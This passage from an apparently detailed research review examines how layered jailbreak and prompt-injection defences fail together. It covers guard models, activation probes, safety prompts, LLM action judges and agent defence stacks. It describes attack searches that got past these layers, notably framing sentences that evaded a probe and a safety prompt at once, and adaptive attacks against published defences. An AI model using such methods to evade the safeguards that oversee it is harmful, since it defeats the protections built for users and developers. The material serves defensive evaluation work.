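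The main finding held in two further checks. In the first, a researcher labelled 618 responses without seeing the automatic judge's verdicts. The responses were chosen mainly because the judge had been inconsistent or had declined to give a verdict. With these labels the baseline was 0.594, and no pair without the guard exceeded it. The second check used the rewriting search. The baseline there was only 0.296, but the one pair that exceeded it did so by just 0.030.

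The comparison with the baseline was meaningless on Llama-2 because the baseline varied too much, with figures of 0.504, 0.237 and 0.171. The evolutionary search obtained only about 15 of the 100 behaviours from the undefended model. After two runs, the results had seemed to confirm those from Vicuna because no pair exceeded the baseline, but the third run changed the baseline too much to support that conclusion. Difficulty also accounted for less of the correlation than on Vicuna, at 34%.

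The method compares layers' failures, so it only works for layers that fail often enough to compare. This makes it least useful for the layers developers care about most, which rarely fail, and Alotaibi and Ahmed have no solution for this.

### The same prompts through every layer

The correlations so far compare behaviours. To compare individual prompts, Alotaibi and Ahmed took the 800 final prompts from one run of every evolutionary search against Vicuna and sent them all through each layer.

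| Defence | Prompts blocked (of 800) | Answers identical to the undefended model's | φ with no defence | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood filter | 0 | 800 | 1.000 | 73.5% |
| Early probe | 0 | 800 | 1.000 | 73.5% |
| Token-anomaly test | 7 | 793 | 0.981 | 72.8% |
| Middle probe | 30 | 770 | 0.942 | 71.1% |
| Safety prompt | 0 | 3 | 0.645 | 71.3% |
| Voting over altered copies | 0 | 0 | 0.440 | 57.0% |
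| Guard model | 786 | 14 | 0.071 | 1.4% |

The likelihood filter and the early probe have a correlation of exactly 1 because neither blocked anything and both passed on Vicuna's own answer every time. The token-anomaly test and the middle probe did nearly the same. The high correlations among these four layers therefore show only that they were inactive, not that they share a blind spot. For the 18 of 21 pairs in which at most one layer changes how the answer is generated, Alotaibi and Ahmed could predict the pair's correlation to within 0.04 from each layer's correlation with the undefended model. They recommend always including the undefended model in such comparisons, because without it inactive layers look like layers that fail together.

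The safety prompt changed the text of almost every answer, but attack success fell only from 73.5% to 71.3%. The correlation of 0.645 implies that the safety prompt stopped about 66 attack prompts that worked without it, and that about 48 others worked only when it was in place. Some of those 48 probably came from the search that had targeted the safety prompt, and others may be grading errors.

On Llama-2, the number of blocked prompts was a poor guide to protection. The middle probe blocked 514 of the 800 prompts, but almost all of those 514 would have failed anyway, so its results still had a correlation of 0.965 with the results of no defence. The token-anomaly test blocked only 295 prompts but stopped many more of those that would have worked, and its correlation was 0.520.

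Testing with shared prompts also corrected a misleading result about voting. In the separate attacks on Llama-2, the search obtained 50% of behaviours with voting and 15% without it, but the search against voting had found stronger prompts. Those prompts succeeded 42% of the time on the undefended model and 53% with voting, a difference that could be chance (p = 0.09). Voting clearly helped on Vicuna, where it reduced the success rate of prompts written for the undefended model from 76% to 54%.

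### Written rules and language-model judges

Yang's layers also all received the same inputs, 1,119 agent actions such as shell commands. Of these, 560 were dangerous enough that a layer should block them. One layer was a set of 174 rules that matched patterns in the action's text. The other four were language models, GPT-5.5 and three Claude models, which classified each action as one to allow, warn about, block or send to a human for review.

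The Claude Haiku and Claude Opus judges each missed 10.5% of the dangerous actions. If their misses were independent, 1.1% of the actions would have got past both, but 5.2% did. The rules missed 13.4%, and 1.3% got past both the rules and the Opus judge, close to the 1.4% expected if their misses were independent. The Opus judge missed 49% of the actions that the Haiku judge missed, but only 9% of those that the rules missed.

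The other pairs followed the same pattern. If sending an action for review does not count as stopping it, any two judges were equivalent to 1.2 to 1.4 independent layers, and all four were equivalent to 1.65. The rules and one judge were equivalent to 1.9 to 2.1. Using judges from different companies did not remove the overlap. Yang later added a DeepSeek model, which together with GPT-5.5 was equivalent to only 1.26 layers.

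The correlations were more stable than the miss rates. When Yang repeated the tests with fixed model versions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 missed 21 of the 560 dangerous actions, while Claude Sonnet 5 had missed 95 in the main experiment. The judges' misses still overlapped heavily with each other and little with those of the rules. Yang also found that the provider had used a different version to answer 50 of the 112 batches of requests for one Claude model, often with only a log field to show it. A developer who relies on a hosted model as a layer could therefore see its miss rate change without having changed anything.

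Yang did not establish that the rules and the judges are independent. A formal test could not rule out a substantial association because both missed too few of the same cases. The result was also weaker on risky code collected by another team. Every layer missed most of those cases, and the misses of the rules and a judge were only about halfway from complete overlap to independence.

Independence also helps little if a layer doesn't detect the threat. The rules missed about 6% of dangerous actions in the two data sets that their developers had used to tune or extend them. In a third data set, which covers cloud systems and other areas the rules were not written for, they missed 52.9%.

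An adaptive attacker could cause a similar failure on purpose. Yang acknowledges that someone who knows the rules can write an action that matches none of them, and the evolutionary search likewise got past the likelihood filter on Vicuna. The rules' low overlap with the judges therefore applies to ordinary dangerous actions and might not hold under an attack aimed at both layers.

### Why a layer's own miss rate did not predict its value

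Yang also measured what each candidate layer adds to a stack of three judges. The last column shows how many dangerous actions the new layer caught after all three judges had missed them, summed over the four ways to choose three judges from four. Here, review counts as a miss.

| Added layer | Miss rate alone | Additional actions caught |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | 13.9% | 86 |
| Rules with an extra set for cloud systems | 11.1% | 86 |
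| Fourth judge | 13.3% (average) | 22 |
| Simple list of 50 forbidden patterns | 85.7% | 9 |

The rules and the fourth judge had almost the same miss rate alone, but the rules caught about four times as many actions that the other three judges had missed. Adding extra rules for cloud systems reduced the rule layer's own miss rate by a fifth but caught nothing that those three judges had missed. On the data set where the extra rules helped the layer most, all four judges had already caught every action the rules newly blocked. A developer who looked only at the layer's own miss rate would have considered the extra rules a clear improvement. The list of forbidden patterns missed six out of seven dangerous actions but still caught some that the judges had missed.

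The important figure is a new layer's miss rate on the inputs that get past the existing layers. The extra cloud rules did not change that rate.

The results also depend on what counts as a catch. GPT-5.5 sent 47 of the 560 dangerous actions to a human, far more than any other layer. It was the most accurate judge if review counts as a catch, missing 1.4% of dangerous actions, but it missed an unremarkable 9.8% if review counts as a miss. Five of Yang's comparisons changed with this choice, and counting review as a catch made GPT-5.5 look better in all five. For example, adding it to the three Claude judges appeared to catch 21 more actions, but 8 of these were sent to a human. GPT-5.5 also seemed less correlated with the other judges, with a φ of 0.15 to 0.25 instead of at least 0.33.

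The right count depends on whether a human reviewer is available and makes good decisions, and Yang had no data on that. The same question applies to chatbot guard models with an intermediate label, such as Qwen3Guard's "controversial".

### Correlated mistakes among language models

Judges in other fields overlap about as much as Yang's. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven developers whether one sentence follows from another, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391. Kohli converted this into a number of independent votes with a formula from survey statistics,

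n = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ̄)

where k is the number of judges and φ̄ is the average correlation. Nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent votes. With this correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time, barely more than the best single model at 71.8%. If the models had voted independently, the majority would have been right about 94% of the time. Asking the models to reason step by step made them slightly less independent, raising the correlation between them to 0.456.

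This formula describes a majority vote, but most jailbreak stacks block a request if any layer flags it. For such a stack, the relevant figure is how often all nine models were wrong together, which was on 51 of 1,000 items. If their errors were independent, it would have been fewer than one. By Yang's measure, nine layers with these error rates would be equivalent to about 2.6 independent layers.

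*SynthAVE* (2026) reports similar figures for 21 judge configurations that checked product labels. The average correlation was 0.36, which makes the 21 judges equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes.

Two larger studies used multiple-choice questions. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on one set of questions and 349 on another. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on the first set and 42% on the second. Choosing wrong answers at random would give 33% and 13%. The more accurate the two models were, the more often they agreed on wrong answers. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend among 130 models, even when comparing only models from different developers.

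None of these judges was classifying jailbreaks, and the multiple-choice results are especially hard to apply to guard models. A guard that misses an attack can give only one wrong answer, so two guards that both miss it always agree. A stack's protection depends on how often its guards miss the same attack, which Kim and colleagues did not measure. Still, if better models make more similar mistakes, upgrading every guard in a stack could lower each one's miss rate but make their remaining misses overlap more.

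### Why do layers fail together?

Shared difficulty is the best-supported explanation, but estimates of its importance depend on how researchers measure it. When measured by how often the undefended model complied, it accounts for 71% of the correlation on Vicuna. Yang estimated an action's difficulty from how many other layers missed it. Difficulty then explained between 32% and 62% of the judges' excess joint misses, depending on which layers Yang used for the estimate and whether review counted as a miss. Kohli measured difficulty by how much people disagreed about an item, and found that it could account for only 0.06 of the 0.39 correlation.

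These results do not necessarily conflict. If researchers use other language models to decide which items are difficult, anything the models have in common, including gaps in their training, looks like difficulty. Measuring difficulty by human disagreement avoids this problem but misses items that are easy for people and hard for models. Consistent with this account, Yang's estimates were lower when the layers used to measure difficulty included the written rules. Yang concludes that the data cannot determine the share due to difficulty.

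A shared model is another possible cause. The likelihood filter, the probes, the safety prompt and the voting defence all depend on the model they protect, so a prompt that disrupts its safety behaviour might weaken several at once. Alotaibi and Ahmed expected to find this, but their data can be explained without it. They suggest testing whether stronger safety training makes the layers' failures less correlated, as it should if the shared model is responsible. The average correlation was indeed lower on Llama-2 (0.285) than on Vicuna (0.585), but the baseline was also lower (0.304 compared with 0.620), so the difference may have nothing to do with the layers.

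Separate judges overlap more when they come from the same model family, but family is not the main source of the overlap. In the product-label study, the correlation was 0.53 within a family and 0.34 between families. Kohli found a smaller difference, about 0.44 within and 0.39 between, and the most strongly correlated pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, came from different families. Kim and colleagues found that models with the same developer or base architecture agreed more often when wrong, but accurate models agreed often even without these links.

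Unrelated models may make the same mistakes because developers train them on much of the same public text, but the evidence for this is indirect. Goel and colleagues found that errors were only slightly more similar on harder questions, so difficulty does not explain why better models are more alike. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) reports that GPT-4.1 and several Claude models sometimes gave the same wrong answer with high confidence, and suggests shared biases from training, shared misconceptions or flawed questions as possible reasons. That comparison covered only 46 questions. None of these studies compared otherwise similar models trained on different text, which would be needed to isolate the effect of training data.

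The grader can also make the layers' results look correlated when they aren't. If it wrongly marks the answers for one behaviour as harmless, every layer appears to have stopped that attack. Random errors hide some of the real correlation. When Alotaibi and Ahmed had the same responses graded twice, the two sets of verdicts had a 0.926 correlation, so random errors were a small part of the variation between runs. Consistent errors are harder to detect because they recur each time. Goel and colleagues found that language-model judges give higher marks to models that make mistakes similar to their own, even after adjusting for accuracy. A grader related to the guard model might overlook the same harmful answers as the guard.

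Finally, layers may fail together because they read the same information. Zanolini (2026), in *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors*, tested models that approve payments and found that false evidence reliably misled only the monitors that read the affected source. Monitors of the same model family that read other records were not misled. A stack of jailbreak defences has fewer separate sources, because the attacker writes the prompt that every input layer reads. A response check in a fresh context reads different text, but the attacker's prompt still influences that text.

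## Can the performance of a whole stack be predicted from its parts?

When Alotaibi and Ahmed combined their layers into complete stacks, more attacks succeeded than the layers' separate test results implied, and the largest stack refused far more harmless requests.

### Attacking assembled stacks

The full stack on Vicuna had seven layers in a fixed order. The first five, which were the likelihood filter, the token-anomaly test, the two activation probes and the guard model, could block a prompt. The last two, the safety prompt and the voting defence, changed how the model generated its answer. The same layers in another order would be a different system and would need a separate test.

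Alotaibi and Ahmed forecast the stack's result by counting the behaviours that the evolutionary search had obtained against every layer when each was tested alone. They then ran the search against the full stack, three times for each of 100 behaviours, and did the same for the stack without the guard model and for four pairs of layers. With no added defence, the search obtained 74% of behaviours.

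| Stack on Vicuna | Forecast from separate attacks | Measured | Best single layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| All seven layers | 1.7% | 2.3% | 3.0% |
| Six layers, without the guard model | 47.3% | 57.3% | 64.7% |
| Likelihood filter and token-anomaly test | 65% | 72.3% | 72.0% |
| Early probe and middle probe | 67% | 74.7% | 72.7% |
| Safety prompt and middle probe | 67% | 75.7% | 73.0% |
| Token-anomaly test and voting | 59% | 65.7% | 64.7% |

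The six layers let through ten percentage points more than forecast (p = 0.0018). They still beat voting, the best single layer, but by 7 points instead of the forecast 17, and the confidence intervals for the six layers and for voting alone overlap. Multiplying the six separate success rates would have given a much worse forecast of 14%, partly because it counts Vicuna's own refusals six times.

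None of the four pairs blocked more attacks than its stronger defence did alone. In these tests, the second layer added running costs and possibly false refusals, but no measurable protection.

### Why the forecasts were too low

Alotaibi and Ahmed conclude that the layers interact in ways that testing them separately cannot reveal. That may be part of the explanation, but their figures suggest a simpler one. Two runs of the search against the same target succeed on somewhat different sets of behaviours. The forecast for a pair of layers counts a behaviour only if two separate searches both succeeded on it, whereas an attack on the assembled pair needs only one search to succeed.

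To see how much this matters, imagine that two runs against undefended Vicuna had been runs against two different layers. Each run obtained about 74% of behaviours, and the correlation between runs averaged 0.62. The identity for joint misses then gives

0.74² + 0.62 × 0.74 × 0.26 ≈ 0.67

The forecast for this imaginary pair would be 67%, but the search obtains 74% when there is no defence, so there is a gap of 7 points even with no layers to interact. The gaps for the four real pairs were between 7 and 9 points. With six layers, the forecast is lower still, because it counts a behaviour only if six separate searches all obtained it.

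A cruder rule, which assumes that each pair is only as good as its stronger member, did better and came within 3 points of the measured result every time. The rule probably works here because most of these layers barely affected the evolutionary search. It would have failed in Luo and Han's fixed tests, where input and output guards together clearly beat the best single guard.

### A safety prompt with an activation probe

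Only one of the four pairs combines a static defence with a runtime check. The search obtained 75.7% of behaviours against the safety prompt and the middle probe together, 75% against the safety prompt alone, and 73.0% against the probe alone. The 95% confidence interval for the pair is 71% to 80%, which includes both single-defence figures and the 74% for the undefended model. These results therefore don't show that the pair is worse than the probe alone, but they also give no sign that either layer helped.

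In the tests with fixed attacks, the safety prompt had worked better against added strings and the probe had blocked most plainly worded requests, so the two layers seemed likely to complement each other.

The search found prompts that got past both the probe and the safety prompt. It ranked candidates that passed the probe above those that did not, and favoured prompts that made the model likely to begin its answer by agreeing, even with the safety prompt in place. In the attack on the probe alone, the final prompts scored an average of 66 points lower than the plainly worded requests, and even the highest-scoring one stayed below the blocking threshold. The search places fluent framing sentences before the request. These sentences apparently lowered the probe's score and weakened the safety prompt at the same time, so the attacker did not have to choose between the two effects.

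This attacker had advantages that a chatbot user normally lacks, including access to the model's token probabilities and the probe's result for every candidate. The pair might do better on a model with more safety training, or against the rewriting search, which had little success against the safety prompt alone.

### Results too close to zero

The results for all seven layers are inconclusive. Out of 300 attempts, 7 succeeded against the full stack, where the forecast was 5, and 9 succeeded against the guard model alone. Even if all the differing outcomes go in the same direction, an exact paired test needs at least six of them to reach the usual 5% significance level. With so few successes, almost any method that predicts a figure near zero will look accurate. Alotaibi and Ahmed tested the stack without the guard for this reason.

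The same happened on Llama-2, which refuses much more readily. None of the 300 attacks succeeded against all seven layers, but only about 4 succeeded against the guard alone. Without the guard, the other six layers let through 6.3% of attacks, nearly five times the forecast of 1.3% (p = 0.0007). The safety prompt alone let through 5.3%, so the other five layers added no measurable protection.

Randomness in the search could also explain much of this gap. Two runs against undefended Llama-2 agree with each other less than two runs against Vicuna do. If two layers had no effect, the same calculation would predict a 6% success rate, but the search succeeds on 15% of behaviours against the undefended model.

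### False refusals in the same stacks

Alotaibi and Ahmed also tested the Vicuna stack on 100 harmless prompts written as counterparts to the harmful requests, and on 400 sampled from OR-Bench, a benchmark for measuring unnecessary refusals. The forecast is the share of prompts that at least one layer refused when tested alone.

| Defence on Vicuna | Matched harmless prompts | OR-Bench |
|---|---|---|
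| None | 8% | 16% |
| Voting over altered copies | 20% | 31% |
| Middle probe | 26% | 25% |
| Guard model | 26% | 35% |
| Safety prompt | 39% | 86% |
| All seven, forecast | 60% | 90% |
| All seven, if refusals were independent | 81% | 97% |
| All seven, measured | 83% | 99.5% |

Because the layers often refuse the same prompts, the stack should have refused only 60 of the 100 prompts in the matched set. It refused those 60 and another 23 that every layer had let through when tested alone. On OR-Bench, the stack answered only 2 of the 400 harmless prompts.

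The 23 extra refusals probably come from the safety prompt and the voting defence acting together. The filters and probes run on the original prompt, so they should give the same results in the stack as they do alone. The safety prompt and the voting defence, however, change what the model does. In separate tests, the model receives either the safety prompt with a clean question or its usual instructions with garbled copies of the question. In the stack, it receives garbled copies and an instruction to be careful.

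Suppose a user asks how fireworks get their colours. The model might answer the clean question with the safety prompt, and most of the garbled copies without the prompt. But with both the garbling and the safety prompt, it might refuse most of the copies, and the vote would then return a refusal.

Alotaibi and Ahmed also suggest that the probes read an internal state that the other layers have already altered, but this is hard to reconcile with their description of the stack, in which the probes run before those layers. The guard model does not seem to be the main cause either, because the other six layers refused 82% of the matched prompts without it, against a forecast of 56%. Testing the safety prompt and voting as a pair on the same harmless prompts would show whether they are responsible.

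The measured rate was the same in all three runs, but this doesn't help confirm it, because the harmless prompts involve no search and each run repeated the same test. The rates would be lower on ordinary traffic, since many of these prompts resemble harmful ones.

### A threshold that did not carry over

One reason for the high refusal rates is that a layer's false alarm rate depends on the prompts used to set its threshold. A developer scores a collection C of harmless prompts and chooses a threshold τ that only a small share α of them exceed:

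τ = the (1 − α) quantile of the scores s(x) for x in C

This sets the false alarm rate only for prompts like those in C. Alotaibi and Ahmed set the middle probe's threshold to block 1% of ordinary instructions, but at that threshold it blocked 26% of the matched harmless prompts and 15% of the OR-Bench prompts.

The early probe seems to detect topics more than harm. Given one prompt from each of two harmless collections, it scores the prompt from one particular collection higher 87% of the time. Given a harmful prompt and a harmless one, it scores the harmful one higher only 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

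In a larger test, *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) also found that thresholds carried over poorly to real users' prompts. It examined four detectors that use a model's internal signals, each on four open models. With thresholds set to flag 5% of a curated set of harmless instructions, a linear probe flagged 12% to 20% of the harmless prompts from ToxicChat, a collection of real user messages. MTK, a detector that compares each prompt's internal representation with those of 1,600 reference prompts, flagged 12% to 27%.

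Resetting the thresholds on real messages brought false alarms back to about 5% but made the detectors miss more attacks. Averaged over 12 kinds of fixed attack, the linear probe's detection rate fell from 95% to 71% on Llama-2 and from 77% to 40% on Vicuna. With false alarms limited to 1%, it detected only 36% of attacks on Llama-2 and 19% on Vicuna. A developer who takes the detection rate from one threshold and the false alarm rate from another will therefore expect performance that no single threshold can achieve.

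Tehabsim and colleagues also found that improving a detector against one attack can weaken it against others. On Llama-3, they replaced 200 of MTK's harmful reference prompts with prompts resembling a particular suffix attack. Detection of that attack rose from 0.2% to 100%, but average detection of the other 11 fell from 79% to 73%. On Mistral, the same change cut average detection of the other attacks from 47% to 10% without improving detection of the targeted attack.

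A threshold can also end up too high. *Measuring the Wrong Thing* (2026) describes an experiment in which a threshold set on harmless prompts caught 3% of attacks in a new data set, where the best available threshold would have caught 25%. A detector can still rank harmful prompts above harmless ones in new data even when its threshold is in the wrong place.

### How one layer can hide another's failure

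Even a test of the whole stack can mislead if one layer stops the attacks before they reach the others. *Which Defense Closes Which Threat?* (Maiorano, 2026) gives an example from tests of protections against risks listed by OWASP, a software security project. The tests used small servers that imitate chatbots. One server limited each user to five requests a second and had other usage limits, but no filter for harmful messages. Another had the same limits plus a filter for known jailbreak phrases.

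Maiorano sent 60 attack prompts and 300 paraphrases in quick succession to two servers, one with a phrase filter and one without. The rate limit rejected almost every request regardless of content, so both servers appeared to block at least 98% of the prompts. With a short delay between requests, which a patient attacker could add, the server without a filter blocked nothing, and the server with the filter blocked 10% of the original prompts and 2% of the paraphrases.

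The servers were simple imitations, so the percentages may not apply to real products, but any fast automated test could run into the same problem. Maiorano also warns that if a developer later removes the limit, for example for customers who need to send many requests, an unrelated weakness that the limit was hiding reappears, even though the layer meant to prevent it has not changed.

The guard model has a similar effect in Alotaibi and Ahmed's stack. Attack success was 2.3% with the guard and 57.3% without it. The full-stack result alone doesn't show how little the other six layers stop. This matters once an attacker can get past the guard, as the rewriting search did for 19% of behaviours.

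### Testing whether a new layer helps

The most direct way to test a new layer is to attack the stack with and without it. The Vicuna results already allow two such comparisons.

| Defence on Vicuna | Attack success | False refusals on matched prompts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 8% |
| Guard model alone | 3.0% | 26% |
| The other six layers | 57.3% | 82% |
| All seven layers | 2.3% | 83% |

Adding the guard to the other six layers cuts the evolutionary search's success rate by 55 points and raises false refusals by one point. Adding those six layers to the guard cuts the search's success rate by less than a point, which could be chance, and raises false refusals by 57 points. If this were the only attack, a developer should keep the guard and drop the rest. But the safety prompt did better than the guard against the rewriting search, so the developer should try several attacks before deciding.

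The test is more sensitive if it compares the same behaviours in pairs. For example, the evolutionary search succeeded in 74% of 300 attempts on undefended Vicuna and in 65% with the voting defence. A test that treats these as two unrelated samples gives a p-value of about 0.01. When Alotaibi and Ahmed matched the attempts by behaviour and run, 43 had succeeded only without voting and 15 only with it. If voting made no difference, these 58 mismatched pairs should split about evenly, and the chance of a split at least this uneven would be about 0.0003.

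Pairing removes much of the variation caused by some behaviours being easier to obtain than others. But the three attempts at each behaviour are not fully independent, so p-values calculated by pooling them are probably somewhat too small.

The attacker should attack each version of the stack afresh, with the same budget and starting prompts. Otherwise a layer with no effect can look slightly harmful, as the safety prompt did in the separate attacks. Testing the new stack on prompts that beat the old one is not enough, because this shows only whether the new layer stops attacks that weren't designed to beat it.

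The test should also include the undefended model, as in the comparison of shared prompts. For the safety prompt and the probe, the undefended figure of 74% shows that neither layer gave any protection against this attack.

Attacking the unchanged stack twice also helps, because it shows how much the results vary by chance. When Alotaibi and Ahmed reran 700 prompts through the same defences, 6.3% of the responses changed, even though they had set the model to choose the most likely token every time. Processing the prompts in different batches had changed the rounding slightly, which was enough to change the model's choice when tokens were almost equally likely.

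The developer should measure false refusals on the complete stack, using harmless messages like those its users send, because rates and thresholds from the individual layers can't be relied on. It should also measure the complete stack's answer quality and running costs. *When LLM Defenses Backfire* (2026) reports that jailbreak defences can make models worse at ordinary tasks, and that defences with several rounds of processing can become prohibitively expensive.

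Testing every combination quickly becomes impractical, since seven layers can form 128 stacks, counting the one with no layers. Removing one layer at a time takes only nine tests, including the full stack and the undefended model. But this can mislead if two layers do the same job, because removing either one changes nothing and both look useless. A developer who then removed both would lose the protection. Layers that appear redundant therefore need another test with all of them removed together.

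### What no successful attacks can show

A test with no successful attacks still leaves room for a real weakness. If each attempt has the same probability p of success, the chance of seeing no successes in 300 attempts is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. Setting this to 5% gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.01

The upper 95% confidence limit on the true success rate is therefore about 1%. This limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of attempts, so lowering it to 0.1% would take about 3,000 attempts without a success.

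This calculation applies to the seven-layer stack on Llama-2, but even a limit of 1% may be too low. The 300 attempts were three tries at each of 100 behaviours. If the outcome depended entirely on the behaviour, the repeats would add no information and the limit would be about 3%.

The limit also holds only for the attacker who made the attempts. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) got past 12 published defences. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, although the original papers had reported success rates near zero for most of the defences.

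A common reply is that a defence can be useful even if a determined attacker can beat it, because it makes attacks take more effort and stops people with less skill or patience. Nasr and colleagues accept this for detectors, which they describe as useful but limited.

The cost of finding a jailbreak can differ greatly between models. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, combined known jailbreak techniques to look for universal jailbreaks, which they defined as working on at least 75% of harmful requests in one area, such as chemical weapons. Finding one by random search cost about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. They found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one, if one existed, would cost at least $14,200. These models differ in training as well as layers, so the comparison does not show how much of the cost comes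 from layering.

The $14,200 figure comes from the same kind of calculation as the 1% limit, so it partly reflects how many combinations the researchers tried. None of 1,000 random combinations worked on the two stronger models, but up to about 0.3% of such combinations could still work. The choice of attacks also mattered a lot on the weaker models. On Grok 4.5, 6.3% of the random combinations were universal jailbreaks, compared with 77% of the 500 that an experienced tester put together. The stronger models withstood both sets, but all of these attacks were fixed in advance.

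Computer Weekly reports that the time testers at Britain's AI Security Institute needed to find a universal jailbreak also rose, from minutes to several hours across several generations of models. How much this delay helps a developer depends on how soon the developer fixes the weakness. Until then, an attacker can reuse the jailbreak for many requests, which spreads the effort of finding it over all of them.

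## How can one layer weaken another or open a new way in?

A new layer can weaken a stack's protection only if it does more than block requests. If a guard model blocks some prompts and passes the rest on unchanged, any attack that succeeds with the guard in place would also have succeeded without it. The guard may still make the product less useful by refusing harmless requests.

A layer that rewrites text, chooses between responses or decides whether other layers run has no such guarantee. The classifier from an earlier section that switched off the hardening for prompts it judged safe is an example. Most of the damage researchers have measured is lost usefulness, and clear cases of lost protection are rare.

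### Layers that change what others read

*DEFENSE COMPOSER* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on rewriting. It studies attacks hidden in the data that an AI agent retrieves (indirect prompt injection), not jailbreaks written by users. The user in this setting is honest, so the defences should never interfere with the user's request.

The agent ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash and carried out simulated banking, travel, office and Slack tasks from AgentDojo, a public benchmark. The researchers implemented 13 defences. Nine, including delimiters, spotlighting and paraphrasing, modify or filter the text that the model reads. One limits the tools available to the agent, one checks each proposed action against the user's request, and two remove suspicious text from what the tools return.

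These 13 defences can form 19,045 ordered stacks of up to four layers. Chen and colleagues tested five four-layer stacks that together use all 13, plus every smaller stack made by leaving layers out. They put each of the resulting 66 variants, including the undefended agent, through 40 harmless runs and 240 attacked runs. Follow-up tests brought the total to 26,222 runs.

| Stack | Harmless tasks completed | Tasks completed under attack | Attack success | Attacked runs with outside changes |
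|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.0% | 63.8% | 13.3% | 53.9% |
| Delimiters, tool filter | 77.5% | 75.0% | 0.4% | 47.9% |
| Paraphrasing, text extraction | 50.0% | 46.3% | 11.3% | 48.8% |
| Action check, command cleaner | 50.0% | 46.3% | 0.0% | 27.4% |
| Spotlighting, two cleaners, action check | 5.0% | 7.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The last column counts attacked runs in which the attack succeeded or the agent used a tool that can change something, for instance by sending a message or editing a file. Many legitimate tasks require such tools. The four-layer stack's score of zero is weak evidence of security, because it scored zero only by making the agent do hardly anything. The agent finished only 2 of 40 harmless tasks.

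Under attack, the agent completed 75.0% of tasks with both delimiters and the tool filter, compared with 48.3% with delimiters alone and 52.9% with the tool filter alone. With both, it also used 40% fewer tokens than it did undefended. The action check and command cleaner stopped every attack, but they raised the average time for a harmless task from 15 seconds to almost 16 minutes.

Chen and colleagues then wrote attacks for particular stacks, using knowledge of the defences and their order. These attacks succeeded in 8 of 100 runs against the four-layer stack and 8 of 100 against delimiters with the tool filter. With so few successes, either true rate could be between about 4% and 15%, so the larger stack may be somewhat stronger or weaker. But there is no sign that any protection it added made up for the tasks it prevented.

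The pair was also more useful than the four-layer stack in other tests. On a second set of AgentDojo tasks, the pair completed 70.0% and the stack 6.3%. On another benchmark, with DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the agent's model, the figures were 85% and 40%.

The kind of defence mattered as well as the number. Pairs that combined a text defence with a tool restriction or action check had an average attack success rate of 1.7%, compared with 7.1% for pairs of text defences. Chen and colleagues point out that a control on actions can still stop an unsafe step after the text defences have failed. Both kinds of pair completed a smaller share of harmless tasks than the better of their two defences did alone, by an average of 16 percentage points for the mixed pairs and 20 for the text pairs.

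### Why the four-layer stack failed

To find out why 38 harmless tasks failed under the four-layer stack, the researchers compared each failure with runs of the same task under fewer layers. In 6 cases, one layer was enough to cause the failure. In 18, no layer caused it alone but the combination did. In another 12, an earlier layer had rewritten or removed information that a later one used, and 2 cases were unclear. Interactions between layers account for 30 of the 38 failures, or 79%. Three of the researchers classified the failures and settled disagreements by discussion.

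Closer study of this stack and others found three recurring faults. One is that a layer destroys or withholds information. In a Slack task, the agent had to send a user the message "Congrats on being the most active user!" The paraphrasing defence changed "Congrats" to "Congratulations", so the message reached the right person with the wrong wording. In another task, the agent had to post in the channel with the most members. It looked up the membership lists, but the action check never received them, so it could not verify the choice and blocked the post. Forwarding the lists solved the problem. The action check made the same mistake when it was the only defence, so a poor connection between components can cause harm even without a second layer.

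Layers can also interfere with each other when they run in the wrong order. The spotlighting defence inserts eight-character markers, and the command cleaner skips any text shorter than eight characters. In one task, the agent had to copy the title "Help me" from one file to another. Spotlighting ran first and lengthened the title from 7 characters to 23, so the cleaner no longer skipped it. The cleaner classified "Help" as an instruction and deleted it, and the agent wrote only "me". When the cleaner ran first, the agent copied the title correctly in all four runs.

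A defence can also cover too much. Spotlighting added its marker to the file number "3" as well as to the file's text. The agent passed the altered number to a tool, which reported that no such file existed. Leaving file numbers unmarked fixed this.

All these examples reduced usefulness, but in one case from the same study, adding a layer also reduced protection. Delimiters and the tool filter together let through 0.4% of attacks. Adding the command cleaner raised this to 3.3%, and completion of harmless tasks fell from 77.5% to 50.0%. The cleaner had sometimes deleted the delimiters. When the researchers made it leave them in place, attack success fell to zero. The first two rates correspond to only about 1 and 8 successful attacks in 240 runs, but the drop after the repair supports the explanation that deleting the delimiters weakened the defence. In another stack, the cleaner deleted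 a reminder of the user's task from all 13 tool results in a banking task.

An automated search for attacks also found one that worked against the four-layer stack but failed when the researchers replayed it on the undefended agent. The search had fitted that attack to text the defences had already altered. This one success doesn't show the stack was weaker overall, because a new search might have found a different attack on the undefended agent.

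### What the repairs recovered

In the four-layer stack, preserving the record of where each piece of cleaned text came from raised the completion rate for harmless tasks from 5.0% to 35.0%, while attack success stayed at zero. The undefended agent completed 80.0% of these tasks.

Swapping the order of two cleaners did not fix the problem when both deleted details the task needed. Passing on notes about a text's source could not replace content that an earlier layer had removed.

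Chen and colleagues turned their results into 11 rules for combining defences. The rules include keeping the user's original request available wherever a layer makes a decision, and protecting identifiers such as file numbers from rewriting. A coding agent running on GPT-6 Astra then repaired six two-layer stacks that the researchers had not used to derive the rules. The original stacks completed 66.7% of harmless tasks. The agent raised this to 85.4% with only the defences' source code, and to 100% with the rules. Recorded attack success was zero before and after the repairs, so the test, which covered just eight tasks, shows only a gain in usefulness.

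Repairs can also make a working stack worse. One of the six stacks completed every harmless task before the repair without the rules, and 71.4% of them after it.

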